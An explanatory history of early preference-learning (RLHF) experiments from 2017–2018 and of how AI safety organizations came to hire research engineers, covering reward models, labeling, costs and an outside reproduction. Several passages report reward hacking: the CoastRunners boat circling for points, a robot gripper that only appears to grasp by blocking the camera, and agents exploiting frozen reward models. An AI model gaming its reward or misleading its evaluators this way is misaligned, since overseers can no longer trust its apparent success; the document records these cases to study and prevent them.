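# The engineering behind early preference-learning experiments, and how AI safety came to recruit engineers

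## Learning from human comparisons, and the two kinds of research job

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on a task for which nobody can write a good scoring rule. People pick the better of two samples of the system's behavior. A second model learns from their picks to score behavior as they would, and the system trains to raise that score. Researchers at OpenAI developed the method for modern neural networks in three experiments. In 2017, together with Google's DeepMind, they taught agents to play video games and move simulated robots. In 2019 they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2, and in 2020 they trained larger language models to write summaries.

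The work had both a safety motive and a practical one. AI safety is the field that tries to prevent AI systems from doing harm their designers did not intend. One branch of it, alignment research, studies how to make systems do what people want. Testing an alignment method on a real system takes working software. In the years around these experiments, safety organizations and career advisers began telling strong programmers that the field needed them.

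### Why a hand-written reward goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step, a program called the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, such as a frame of a video game, and sends back an action. The environment returns a number, the reward. The agent picks actions according to its policy, which *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) defines as a function that gives the probability of each action in a given state. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it to increase total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a point that arrives a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point today. In this set-up, the designer specifies what the agent should achieve only through the reward.

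A reward is easy to specify for a board game, because the rules determine who won. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks for which it can be unclear how to compute a reward from a robot's sensors. A designer can write an approximate reward, but training will then increase that reward whether or not the egg gets scrambled.

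A well-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, so they had included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found a lagoon where three targets keep reappearing and circled there, knocking them over each time, while it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

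DeepMind (2020) explained that the points for targets were a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps toward the real goal, and that adding such a reward can change which policy is best. A stronger learning algorithm would not have helped, because circling was the better policy under the score as written.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) called this kind of failure reward hacking and illustrated it with a fictional office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision. If it is rewarded for using bleach, because more bleach ordinarily means more cleaning, it may pour the bleach down the drain. The bleach case is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one once people use it as a target.

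Amodei and colleagues agreed that a competent designer could avoid some of these failures by choosing better rewards. With simple systems, developers can often catch a broken reward in testing and fix it, though sometimes only with substantial extra engineering. But Amodei and colleagues thought the causes were general, because a designer can seldom measure the goal itself and has to reward something close to it. They also thought that the chance of an exploitable flaw grows with the complexity of the agent, much as the chance of a bug grows with the complexity of a program, so the problem would get worse as agents improve.

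### From comparisons to a reward model

When a reward is hard to write, a designer can try to get it from people. One way is for a person to demonstrate the task, so that the agent can copy the behavior or infer a reward from it. This doesn't work when no person can do the task well, for example when the robot has many joints and a body very different from ours. Another way is for a person to give the reward directly. Christiano and colleagues considered that impractical because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which would take too much human time to score. Instead, they collected a much smaller number of human judgments and trained a model on them to do the scoring. They called it a reward predictor, but it is now usually called a reward model.

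They also asked people for comparisons instead of numerical scores. In some domains people found comparisons easier to give, and the comparisons proved just as useful for learning what people wanted. A comparison is only a choice between two things, though, and a policy trains on numbers. To get from one to the other, the researchers used a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each of two samples, A and B, a score, and the formula turns the two scores into a prediction:

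P(A preferred to B) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72. Dividing 7.39 by their sum, 10.11, gives about 0.73, so the formula predicts that about 73 people in 100 would pick A. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a 3-point lead for A gives about 95 percent.

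Only the difference between the two scores affects the probability, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73 percent. Because comparisons alone cannot determine where zero lies, Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the rewards to an average of zero before training the policy on them. They likened the scale to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. When a sample is a stretch of behavior, such as a short video clip, its score is the sum of the rewards for all its steps.

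Fitting the reward model means finding scores under which people's actual answers are likely. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the current scores do. For each comparison, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. With the prediction of 73 percent for A, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A. If the person picks B, to which the model gave only 27 percent, the loss is 1.31.

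Training reduces the loss by raising the score of the answer the person picked and lowering the score of the other, each in proportion to the probability the model had given the rejected answer. If the person picks B, that probability is 0.73, so with a step size of 1, A's score falls from 2 to 1.27 and B's rises from 1 to 1.73. The model now gives A only a 39 percent chance of being preferred. If B keeps winning, further steps widen its lead. Had the person picked A, each score would have moved by only 0.27, widening the gap from 1 to about 1.54. In a real reward model, a neural network computes the scores, so training adjusts the network's weights, which also shifts the scores of similar samples.

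People also disagree with one another. When they do, the loss is lowest where the predicted share matches the real one. If three people in four prefer A, the minimum is at a score gap of about 1.1. A large gap therefore means that people agree on the order, which is slightly different from A being much better.

The formula is also a simplified theory of how people judge. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated judges with more humanlike failings. Some gave extra weight to the end of a clip, some skipped pairs in which neither clip showed the wanted behavior, and some gave the wrong answer one time in ten. The two leading algorithms they tested did fairly well with accurate judges and often poorly with judges who made errors. The results of an experiment therefore depend on the quality of the labeling as well as the code.

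Every experiment of this kind has to connect a policy in training, people who label its behavior, and a reward model in training. In the 2017 design, people compared samples of the policy's behavior, the reward model trained on their comparisons, and the policy trained on rewards from the updated model. All three ran at the same time, without waiting for one another. Combining them causes difficulties that none of the parts has alone. The policy's target moves whenever the reward model changes, and Christiano and colleagues chose their reinforcement-learning algorithms with that in mind.

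A policy can also hack a learned reward. Amodei and colleagues had warned that a learned reward function might give absurdly high values to some odd inputs, and training a policy is in effect a search for high values. Fresh comparisons on the policy's latest behavior can catch this. When the final behavior is bad, the fault may lie in the policy, the labels, the reward model or the code that joins them, and it may not be possible to tell which from the behavior alone.

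### Research engineers and research scientists

AI organizations hire people for this work under two main titles, research engineer and research scientist. FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety institute, says in its vacancy notice *Research Engineer* that the engineer implements machine-learning algorithms, runs experiments and analyzes results. Applicants need significant experience in software engineering or in applying machine learning, and FAR.AI encourages strong programmers who are new to machine learning to apply. Its *Research Scientist* notice is for people who can scope research directions, take charge of research agendas and publish findings, and it lists a PhD or several years of research experience among the qualifications. Organizations hire research engineers mainly to build, run and debug a project's software and experiments, and research scientists mainly to choose the questions,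 design the studies and interpret the results.

FAR.AI acknowledges "significant overlap" between the two jobs. Its engineers may propose new directions and receive credit as authors on papers, and its scientists also implement and run experiments. Applicants for either job take a 72-minute programming test. Advertised pay starts at $100,000 for engineers and $120,000 for scientists, and goes up to $190,000 for both.

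In a hiring post from around 2022, two alignment teams at DeepMind described a spectrum of roles from scientist to software engineer, with research engineers in between. They wanted scientists to have a stronger record of research and papers, and software engineers to be better at building large, shared software. They did not expect engineers to have a PhD. Their rough test was whether an applicant could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. They added that research engineers can and do propose and lead projects.

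The same post shows that the need for engineering varies with the size of the model. Experience with high-performance computing and large codebases was valuable on the team that worked mostly on large language models, while many of the other team's projects used smaller models and were easier to engineer.

Other employers hardly separate the jobs. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* vacancy is for people who could call themselves "both a scientist and an engineer". Google DeepMind's notice for *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment* lists strength in both research and engineering as an expectation for everyone on the team. In 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute advertised a *Research Engineer* job, working with research scientists to design, implement and run experiments, and a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* job that covers both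 titles. All these notices came after the three experiments, so they are evidence of what the titles came to mean, not of how OpenAI divided the work in 2017.

### The field around 2016

In 2016 much of the best-known work on AI safety involved no trained models. The groups most associated with the subject, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, studied the risks of very advanced future systems, and Amodei and colleagues remarked in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that neither had focused much on modern machine learning. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". Many AI researchers wanted to leave such questions alone. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, an interview for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, recalled how often speakers at that summer's White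 House symposia on AI had insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues. *Concrete Problems* proposed a way around the dispute. It argued that researchers could study accidents in present-day machine learning without invoking superintelligence, and it paired each of five problems with experiments they could begin at once. In one, an agent has to move a block through a room full of vases, and the researchers check whether it learns to spare the vases without being told to. These accounts come from people who were arguing for a change, and they are a little too stark, since Amodei and colleagues themselves reviewed a large machine-learning literature on robustness and safe exploration.

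Another of their proposals, close to the 2017 experiment, was for an agent to learn Atari games from a small number of direct reward signals, perhaps with a trained model estimating the rest. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were among the researchers on both papers. The basic approach of learning from preferences was older. Akrour and colleagues had used it in 2012 and 2014, on small problems and with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues described their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, in which large neural networks replace the hand-coded features. If they were right, much of the advance lay in making a known idea work on far harder tasks, which is the sort of work organizations hire research engineers to do.

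The remaining questions are what the experiments required of the people who built them, in code, computing, debugging and paid labeling, and whether they changed the advice that safety organizations and career advisers gave to engineers. Anthropic still names both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and learning from human preferences among the earlier directions that its research continues. But that connection is weak evidence that the experiments changed the advice, and the dates complicate the case. Prominent career advice for engineers was already circulating in 2018, after the first experiment but before either of the two on language models.

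## 2017: Training game-playing agents from human comparisons

OpenAI and DeepMind announced the first of the three experiments in June 2017. The team trained agents to play seven Atari video games and to control simulated robots in eight tasks, using people's comparisons in place of a score. Christiano later told TIME that they had picked games and simulated robots because those were the two areas where deep reinforcement learning worked best. Each task also had a hand-written reward function already, which the team could hide from the agents and then use to measure what they had learned.

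### Three processes running at once

Policy training works much as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent acts in the game or simulator, and the software records what it observes and does as a trajectory. The current reward model, instead of the game, supplies a reward for each step, and a standard algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total. For Atari the team used A2C (advantage actor-critic), which favors actions that turn out better than the system's running estimate of how well the agent is doing. For the robots they used TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which limits how far the policy can change in one update.

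Meanwhile, a second process cuts clips of one to two seconds from the trajectories and shows pairs of them to a person. The person picks the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software discards "can't tell" answers. A third process fits the reward model to the stored answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and sends the updated model back to policy training.

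The three processes run at very different speeds, so none of them waits for the others. A labeler took three to five seconds to judge a pair of clips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work, one simulated robot gathered about 70 hours of experience while a person spent less than an hour judging it. An agent that stopped for every answer would have been idle most of the time. The drawback is that each process uses slightly outdated inputs. The policy may be training on a reward model that has no comparisons of its latest behavior, while labelers judge clips from an earlier version of the policy.

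Amodei had seen asynchronous software cause trouble in Universe, an OpenAI project that let agents learn from thousands of browser games. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, an interview for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, that Universe's design forced the agent's parallel workers to run out of step. This suited machine learning poorly, for reasons the team understood only later, and OpenAI was moving to a more synchronous design. In the preference experiment, the 16 workers that played each Atari game ran in step, and only the three large processes ran independently. No published account links that choice to Universe, but it kept the asynchronous part of the system small.

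### Keeping the learned reward usable

The reward model starts each run with random weights, so its initial scores are meaningless. A policy trained on them could settle into bad behavior and never recover. The team therefore used a policy that acted at random to collect the first 500 comparisons for each Atari game and the first quarter of the comparisons for each robot task. On Atari, they also trained the reward model on those comparisons for 200 epochs (passes through the data) before the policy began to learn.

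Training needed new comparisons throughout, because a policy that improves reaches situations that the early comparisons don't cover. Christiano and colleagues wanted a good reward model from the start and fresh labels later, so they gradually reduced the labeling rate, a schedule they called label annealing. On Atari the rate was roughly proportional to 5 million / (T + 5 million), where T is the number of frames so far. By 5 million frames the rate had halved, and by 20 million it had fallen to a fifth. The robot tasks used the same formula with 2 million in place of 5 million. Old comparisons could still outnumber the new ones as they accumulated, so on Atari the reward model trained continuously on only the latest 3,000.

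The team also rescaled the rewards to a fixed spread, with a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Otherwise, as the reward model became more confident in its predictions of people's preferences, the gaps between its scores would tend to widen, and the policy would receive larger rewards for the same behavior. Rescaling also let the team keep the settings that already worked with the games' real rewards. The only setting they changed was in TRPO, which can stop exploring too early when the reward keeps changing. They added an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions varied.

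With only a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons, a neural network can memorize the answers instead of learning what people like. To catch this, the team held out 1/e of the comparisons, about 37 percent, and checked the reward model on them. They adjusted a penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularization, to keep the loss on the held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio is a sign of memorizing, and a lower one suggests that the penalty is too strong.

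Held-out data can reveal memorizing, but errors on behavior that nobody has judged yet are harder to catch. Leike told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that neural networks are bad at specifying their own uncertainty. They give confident answers even to new kinds of input, so the system goes on assigning rewards where it has no basis for them. The team's partial remedy was an ensemble of three reward models, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons. The software rescaled each model's output and averaged the three, so an odd score from one model had only a third of the weight.

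The ensemble also helped to choose which clips to show people. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict the human answer, and sent out the pairs on which the predictions differed most. Suppose the three models put the chance of a person preferring the left clip at 90, 50 and 10 percent for one pair, and all put it at 60 percent for another. The first pair goes to the labeler, because the answer will correct at least one of the models. This was meant to save human time, but in some tasks it gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would improve the reward model.

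Labelers also misclick at some constant rate, however obvious the right answer is. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, if the model gives clip A a 10-point lead and a labeler clicks on B by mistake, the loss is about 10, and training pulls the two scores together almost as hard as it can. The team therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time, so the predicted chance of a click on B never falls below 5 percent. This reduces the loss for that click to about 3 and its pull on the scores to less than a thousandth of what it was.

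### Hiding the answer from the agent

Some of the engineering prevented false successes. In the standard versions of the robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over. If rewards happen to be positive on most steps, an agent collects more by staying upright, so it can learn to do so without any comparisons and still appear to have learned from people. Christiano and colleagues removed these endings and put a penalty for falling into the hidden reward, so the agent could learn about it only through comparisons. On Atari, they stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or when a game ended, which turned play into one continuous episode.

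The team put a black box over the on-screen score in all seven Atari games, because a reward model could have learned to read it. They also covered the enemy ship count in the shooting game BeamRider and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro. In the robot tasks, they dropped the usual penalty for large forces, because a person can't judge forces by watching a clip.

### The people who compared the clips

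Most of the labelers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They signed up for a slot in a spreadsheet, opened a web page, and judged one pair of clips after another, using the arrow keys for speed. Before labeling an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes, because a game is hard to understand from clips shorter than two seconds.

The team's written instructions specified much of what a reward function normally would. For the one-legged Hopper robot, contractors had to prefer the clip in which the robot's center moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by height. For Atari, they had to judge only what happened in the clip, not how the agent got into its situation. A clip that started after the agent's death counted as average play, and one that showed the death counted as bad. For the four-legged Ant robot, the instruction to put standing upright first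 helped so much that training on human comparisons clearly worked better than training on error-free ones generated from the task's own reward. That reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

Contractors gave feedback at varying rates, so the labeling rate only approximately followed the planned annealing schedule, and labels could bunch up on a narrow range of situations. Different contractors labeling the same run did not always agree. On Hopper, progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual labeling schedule. For two of the robot tasks, one author did the labeling because the team ran short of time.

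Even a careful labeler can judge only what the clip shows. OpenAI's announcement describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The team fixed this without changing the learning algorithm, by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

### Results

The robot and Atari experiments used the same general design at different sizes:

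| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Reward model | 2 layers of 64 units | 4 image-processing layers of 16 filters, then a layer of 64 units |
| Policy algorithm | TRPO | A2C, for 50 million steps |
| Runs with human labels | 1 per task | 1 per game |
| Runs per task with synthetic labels or the true reward | 5 | 3 |

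Each Atari comparison used two 25-step clips, so 5,500 comparisons covered 275,000 steps, just over half a percent of the agent's experience. The reward model generalized from those steps to the rest.

The synthetic labels came from a program that always preferred the clip with more of the hidden reward, which let the team separate the limits of the method from human error. On the robots, 700 synthetic labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on every task, though training was less stable. With 1,400 labels, the method did slightly better than the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward gave the agent more useful feedback along the way, and the conference version of their paper adds that differences in reward scale or exploration settings might explain the improvement. Human labels ranged from about half as efficient as synthetic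 ones to equally efficient.

Atari games were harder, though on BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to ordinary reinforcement learning. On Seaquest and Qbert the agents approached that performance more slowly, and on SpaceInvaders and Breakout they improved a lot without reaching it. Agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40 percent fewer synthetic labels. With human labels the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote more bluntly in *Learning through human feedback* that the system had failed to work at all on games like Qbert and Breakout.

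On Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons beat the one that A3C, the asynchronous relative of A2C, had trained on the real score. An agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from. Labelers, however, rewarded any progress toward passing.

Each task had only one run with human labels, which was compared with an average of three or five runs with synthetic labels. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that deep reinforcement learning is notoriously unstable, and that training the same agent from ten different random starting points can give quite different results. The large successes and failures are probably real, but a small gap between human and synthetic labels could easily be luck.

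The team also trained behaviors for which no reward function existed. The Hopper robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. The Half-Cheetah robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. Someone at OpenAI wrote a backflip reward by hand, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor based on the robot's height and movement. This took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. The researchers gave the feedback for all three behaviors themselves, so these results don't show that someone outside the team could have taught them as quickly.

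### What happened without fresh labels

The team also ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time and running it again. Gathering all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout hurt performance the most. With this change, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it endlessly hit the ball back and forth in the same sequence.

Leike and his DeepMind co-authors explained that the agent keeps exploring after the labels stop, so the reward model has to score situations it has no feedback on. It can score some of them too highly, and the policy then learns to seek them out. In this case the agent came to prefer a long rally to either winning or losing a point.

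Labeler error can't explain this, because the ablations used only synthetic labels. The reward model had about 5,000 correct comparisons but still failed because they all came from before the policy had learned anything. The remedy was software that kept the labeling page, the reward model and the policy connected and working for the whole run.

Other ablations supported the team's early choices. On the robots, a reward model trained on comparisons worked much better than one trained to predict the true numerical reward of each clip, probably because those rewards varied so much in size. On Atari, neither was consistently better. Using single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips improved the model more per clip but less per frame, and people needed some time just to understand what they were looking at. The team therefore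 tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time grew linearly with length.

### Cost and size

This collaboration between two of the best-known AI laboratories did not need large-scale infrastructure. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues calculated the cost of one Atari run, which took about a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics card. The machine cost about $700 a month, so the computing for a run cost about $25. Labeling 5,000 pairs took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The reward model was also small, with well under a million weights.

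The footnote covers only one successful run. For the Atari ablations, the team made five changes to the system, ran each on seven games, and averaged three runs in nearly every case. That is about 105 runs, which would cost about $2,600 at $25 each. On a single machine they would have taken more than three months, so the team presumably rented several, though the work did not require a computing cluster. Failed attempts and salaries would add to the cost, and salaries would have been by far the largest part.

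The labeling bill was slightly larger than the computing bill and more likely to grow. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) pointed out that tasks such as cooking a meal or sending emails would require more feedback and could become expensive.

The software was also compact. RL-Teacher, the open-source version OpenAI released in August 2017, had under 1,000 lines of Python, not counting the agents, according to OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback*. It was harder to set up than its length suggests. Its instructions require the user to run the training program, a website for the labelers, a separate server for the videos, and an online storage account to hold the clips. A rented server usually has no monitor, so the user also has to install a virtual display before the simulator can draw anything for people to judge.

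These pieces can fail without an error message. The software kept training a policy on a wrong or outdated reward in the cases of the rallying Pong agent, the gripper in front of the camera and the contractor who kept odd hours.

The *rl-teacher* instructions give a sensible way to find which part is at fault. The user first trains an agent on the task's real reward, without a reward model, to check the simulator and the learning algorithm. The second run uses a reward model and synthetic labels, to check the reward model and its link to the policy. People provide labels only in the third run. If the first two runs work and the third does not, the fault probably lies with the labels or the labeling page. The paper's results on the standard robot tasks and Atari games allow the same checks, because they include synthetic-label and true-reward runs alongside each human-label run.

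### Who built it

The paper has six authors. Christiano and Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind. The version posted online gives no affiliation for the sixth, Tom Brown. The conference version lists him at Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI.

None of the authors published a statement of who did what. Contractors were supposed to message "@tom" on Slack when the labeling server ran out of clips for more than a couple of minutes, so Brown probably ran that part of the system. The *rl-teacher* instructions credit Christiano and Amodei with the design of the system, and Max Harms, who was not an author of the paper, with writing substantial portions of the public version. The episode notes for Lightcone Podcast's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025) describe Brown as a self-taught engineer who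 had founded a startup. This evidence is consistent with two researchers designing the method and an engineer building much of the OpenAI side, but doesn't prove it.

Less is known about the DeepMind side. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that DeepMind employed research engineers to work with researchers on implementation, which left the researchers more time for conceptual questions. He was describing the company in general and did not mention any engineer's part in this project.

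In July 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person due within weeks, in an organization of about 55. He was looking for more people, and the June announcement of the experiment had ended by inviting anyone interested in working on such problems to join the team. The invitation did not mention engineers.

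## 2018: An outside reproduction and career advice for programmers

The 2017 experiment needed little computing or code, so one person outside the laboratories could hope to repeat it. Matthew Rahtz tried as a side project, after reading several recommendations that reproducing a paper is a good way to improve at machine learning. In 2018, OpenAI and DeepMind also extended the method, and 80,000 Hours published detailed advice for people who wanted to work on AI safety, some of it for programmers without a PhD.

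### Rahtz's reproduction

Rahtz set three milestones and reached them all. First, an agent learned to move a dot to the middle of a square, using comparisons supplied by a program. Next, an agent learned to play Pong, again using a program's comparisons. Last, an agent learned to stay alongside other cars in Enduro, using a person's comparisons of clips. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), he recalled that he had expected the project to take three months and had thought this estimate pessimistic, but it took about eight.

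Life outside the project caused part of the delay, but much of it was debugging. Getting the program to work on a supposedly simple environment took him four times as long as writing the first version.

Like the original, his system ran policy training, labeling and reward-model training at the same time. Video clips were plentiful, so the policy program sent one only when the queue was empty and discarded the rest. The labeling program instead waited until the queue had room for each human answer, because those were scarce. The policy and reward-model programs each held a copy of the reward model, and every update had to reach both copies while the run continued.

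Rahtz's reproduction worked without many features of the original. He asked for comparisons at a constant rate, used one reward model instead of three, picked clips at random and skipped the self-adjusting penalty on large weights. He also dropped the assumption that labelers answer at random 10 percent of the time, because he couldn't see how to program it so that it would affect training. Small mistakes in the parts he did build caused much more trouble than these omissions.

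In the worst case, Rahtz's training runs failed for a couple of months. Neural networks usually train better on normalized inputs, which are shifted and rescaled to a standard range. His program sent the game images to both the policy and the reward model, but he had forgotten to normalize them for the reward model. He had also made a mistake in normalizing the rewards. The obvious check was whether the reward model predicted the comparisons accurately, and it did. But that check only tests whether the preferred clip gets the higher score, so rewards on a bad scale can pass it and still ruin the policy's training.

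He found the cause after noticing that training improved far more than he could explain when he gave the network the difference between successive frames instead of the frames themselves. Subtracting one frame from the next sets an unchanging background to zero, which suggested that the background's raw values had been causing the trouble.

A second bug involved dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to keep it from simply memorizing its examples. The reward model compares two clips by running each through its own copy of the same network. Rahtz's program switched off different parts in each copy, so it did not treat the clips alike. When he corrected this, training stopped working, although the reward model's accuracy looked the same. For several months he also missed a bug in how parallel parts of his program ran together, because its only visible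 symptom was a slight, steady fall in frames processed per second.

Random variation made the diagnosis harder. Near the end, Rahtz took a job that had once solved the dot task and ran it again from three different random starting points, and only one run succeeded. At that success rate, a single test of a correct change would fail two times in three, and three tests would all fail about 30 percent of the time. Testing an idea on Pong therefore meant three runs of about ten hours each on 16 processors, or 480 processor-hours.

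Rahtz spent about $850 on computing, on top of free time on his university's cluster. That is 34 times the $25 one Atari run cost the original team. The comparison is a little unfair, since he was learning as he went, but it gives some idea of how much the price of a successful run leaves out.

Rahtz thought the slow feedback meant he had to change his method. In ordinary programming, a test takes seconds or minutes, so trying the first idea that comes to mind is often quicker than thinking. With ten-hour runs, the same habit can waste a week. He began to spend up to an hour, and sometimes several days, working out every possible cause of a problem before he started a run. He logged the question each run was meant to answer. Before each run, he also asked himself how surprised he would be if it failed. If the answer was "not very", he looked for the likely reason and fixed it first.

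By the end, his engineering had improved a lot, but his research ability, which he had set out to improve, had not improved much. He concluded that the harder part of research is finding ideas that are interesting, concrete and manageable, and that reading influential papers and writing critiques of them might have taught him more. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible, since someone who reproduces a paper starts with the research question and design already settled.

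### The laboratories' extension

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) addressed two weaknesses of the 2017 method. An agent that starts by acting at random may never reach the interesting parts of a game, so people have nothing useful to compare. Comparisons also provide little information, only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. The team, four researchers from DeepMind and two from OpenAI, added recordings of an expert game tester playing. The agent first learned to imitate these demonstrations and then improved by training on a reward model.

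The team tested nine Atari games, six from the 2017 experiment and three chosen because they are hard to explore. The full schedule of 6,800 comparisons took about nine hours of labeling at the team's rate of 750 an hour. With that many comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in most of the games. In two of the new games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. The team reported superhuman play on Pong and Enduro, but the standard on Pong was low, since the expert had lost by an average of 8 points.

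The 2017 system ran all three processes at once, but this software alternated between them. In each of 500 rounds, the agent played 100,000 steps with a fixed reward model, the software picked new clips for labeling, and the reward model trained again. When people did the labeling, they completed a batch about every six hours, or 12 rounds. The team also dropped the ensemble of reward models, as Rahtz had, because using it to choose clips worked no better than choosing them at random, and it slowed the updates. Their appendix includes the formula for labeler error that Rahtz had not been able to work out: multiply the predicted probability by 0.9 and add 0.05.

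The most important experiment for later work tested whether a finished reward model could be reused. The team took the reward model from the most successful run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This never gave significantly better results than learning the reward and the policy together, though it should have been easier, and the results were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The agent exploited loopholes in the reward model, so the model's scores rose steeply while the real score collapsed.

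The frozen models had learned from comparisons collected throughout a successful run, unlike the reward model that misled the rallying Pong agent in 2017, but new agents could still exploit them. When labeling continued during training, people could mark down a loophole once the agent began to use it often. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models, although scores sometimes dipped temporarily with continued labeling too.

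Human labels did better than synthetic ones only on BeamRider, and clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Some of this was because labelers chose wrongly 5 to 10 percent of the time. The rest came from labelers trying to be helpful. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score does not punish, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they prioritized hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart.

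Even a laboratory team had trouble with the kind of details that had held Rahtz up. The software hid the on-screen score in both the expert's recordings and the agent's frames, but a small misalignment between the two cut the agent's scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. The team noticed this by accident, and all their attempts to make the agent less sensitive to it hurt performance. They also listed six ideas that had not significantly improved overall results, including sharing weights between the policy and the reward model, which made training unstable. The learning algorithm mattered too. The team had replaced the 2017 algorithm with a version of DQN, which estimates the future reward of each possible action. With no demonstrations and a roughly similar number of comparisons, the DQN version scored 3,000 on BeamRider, compared with 10,000 for the 2017 algorithm,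 and 1,600 on Enduro, compared with zero.

### Leike's advice: a PhD first

In an interview published in March 2018, Leike, who had worked on both papers, told Wiblin and Harris how to follow him into alignment research. He recommended a degree in computer science and mathematics, with hard courses rather than easy ones, then at least one published paper, then a PhD in machine learning. He advised students to look for a supervisor with time to teach, who is often not the most famous one.

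He gave several reasons. Employers usually required a PhD for research jobs. DeepMind's safety team wanted to hire more people with a machine-learning PhD or equivalent experience, but too few such people were excited about safety. Online courses and free papers could teach the techniques but not how to do research. He also thought that people who tried early on to work as independent safety researchers tended not to succeed, and that many newcomers rushed into safety before building up their skills. The PhD itself mattered less to him than the skills that came with it. A PhD took five or six years in the United States, or three or four in Europe after a master's degree.

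Leike made an exception for research engineers, who did not strictly need a PhD but had to be very good at coding, understand machine learning and follow the research. He disagreed with Amodei about how people could tell whether research suited them. As Leike recalled it, Amodei's test was to implement models from recent papers quickly and see whether the results matched and the work was fun. Leike gave more weight to whether people became obsessed with questions nobody could answer, and whether they could explain new ideas clearly. Rahtz's experience supports Leike on this point, since eight months of implementation taught Rahtz engineering but little about choosing questions.

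Some safety work called for still more theory. Leike thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was working on the mathematics of reliable agents, would probably want its researchers to have a PhD in logic or something similar. He had started out in theory himself, with a largely theoretical PhD and about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute. He moved to DeepMind after deciding that experiments were more valuable, because few people had tried them and progress seemed easier.

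### Olsson and Ziegler: engineering instead

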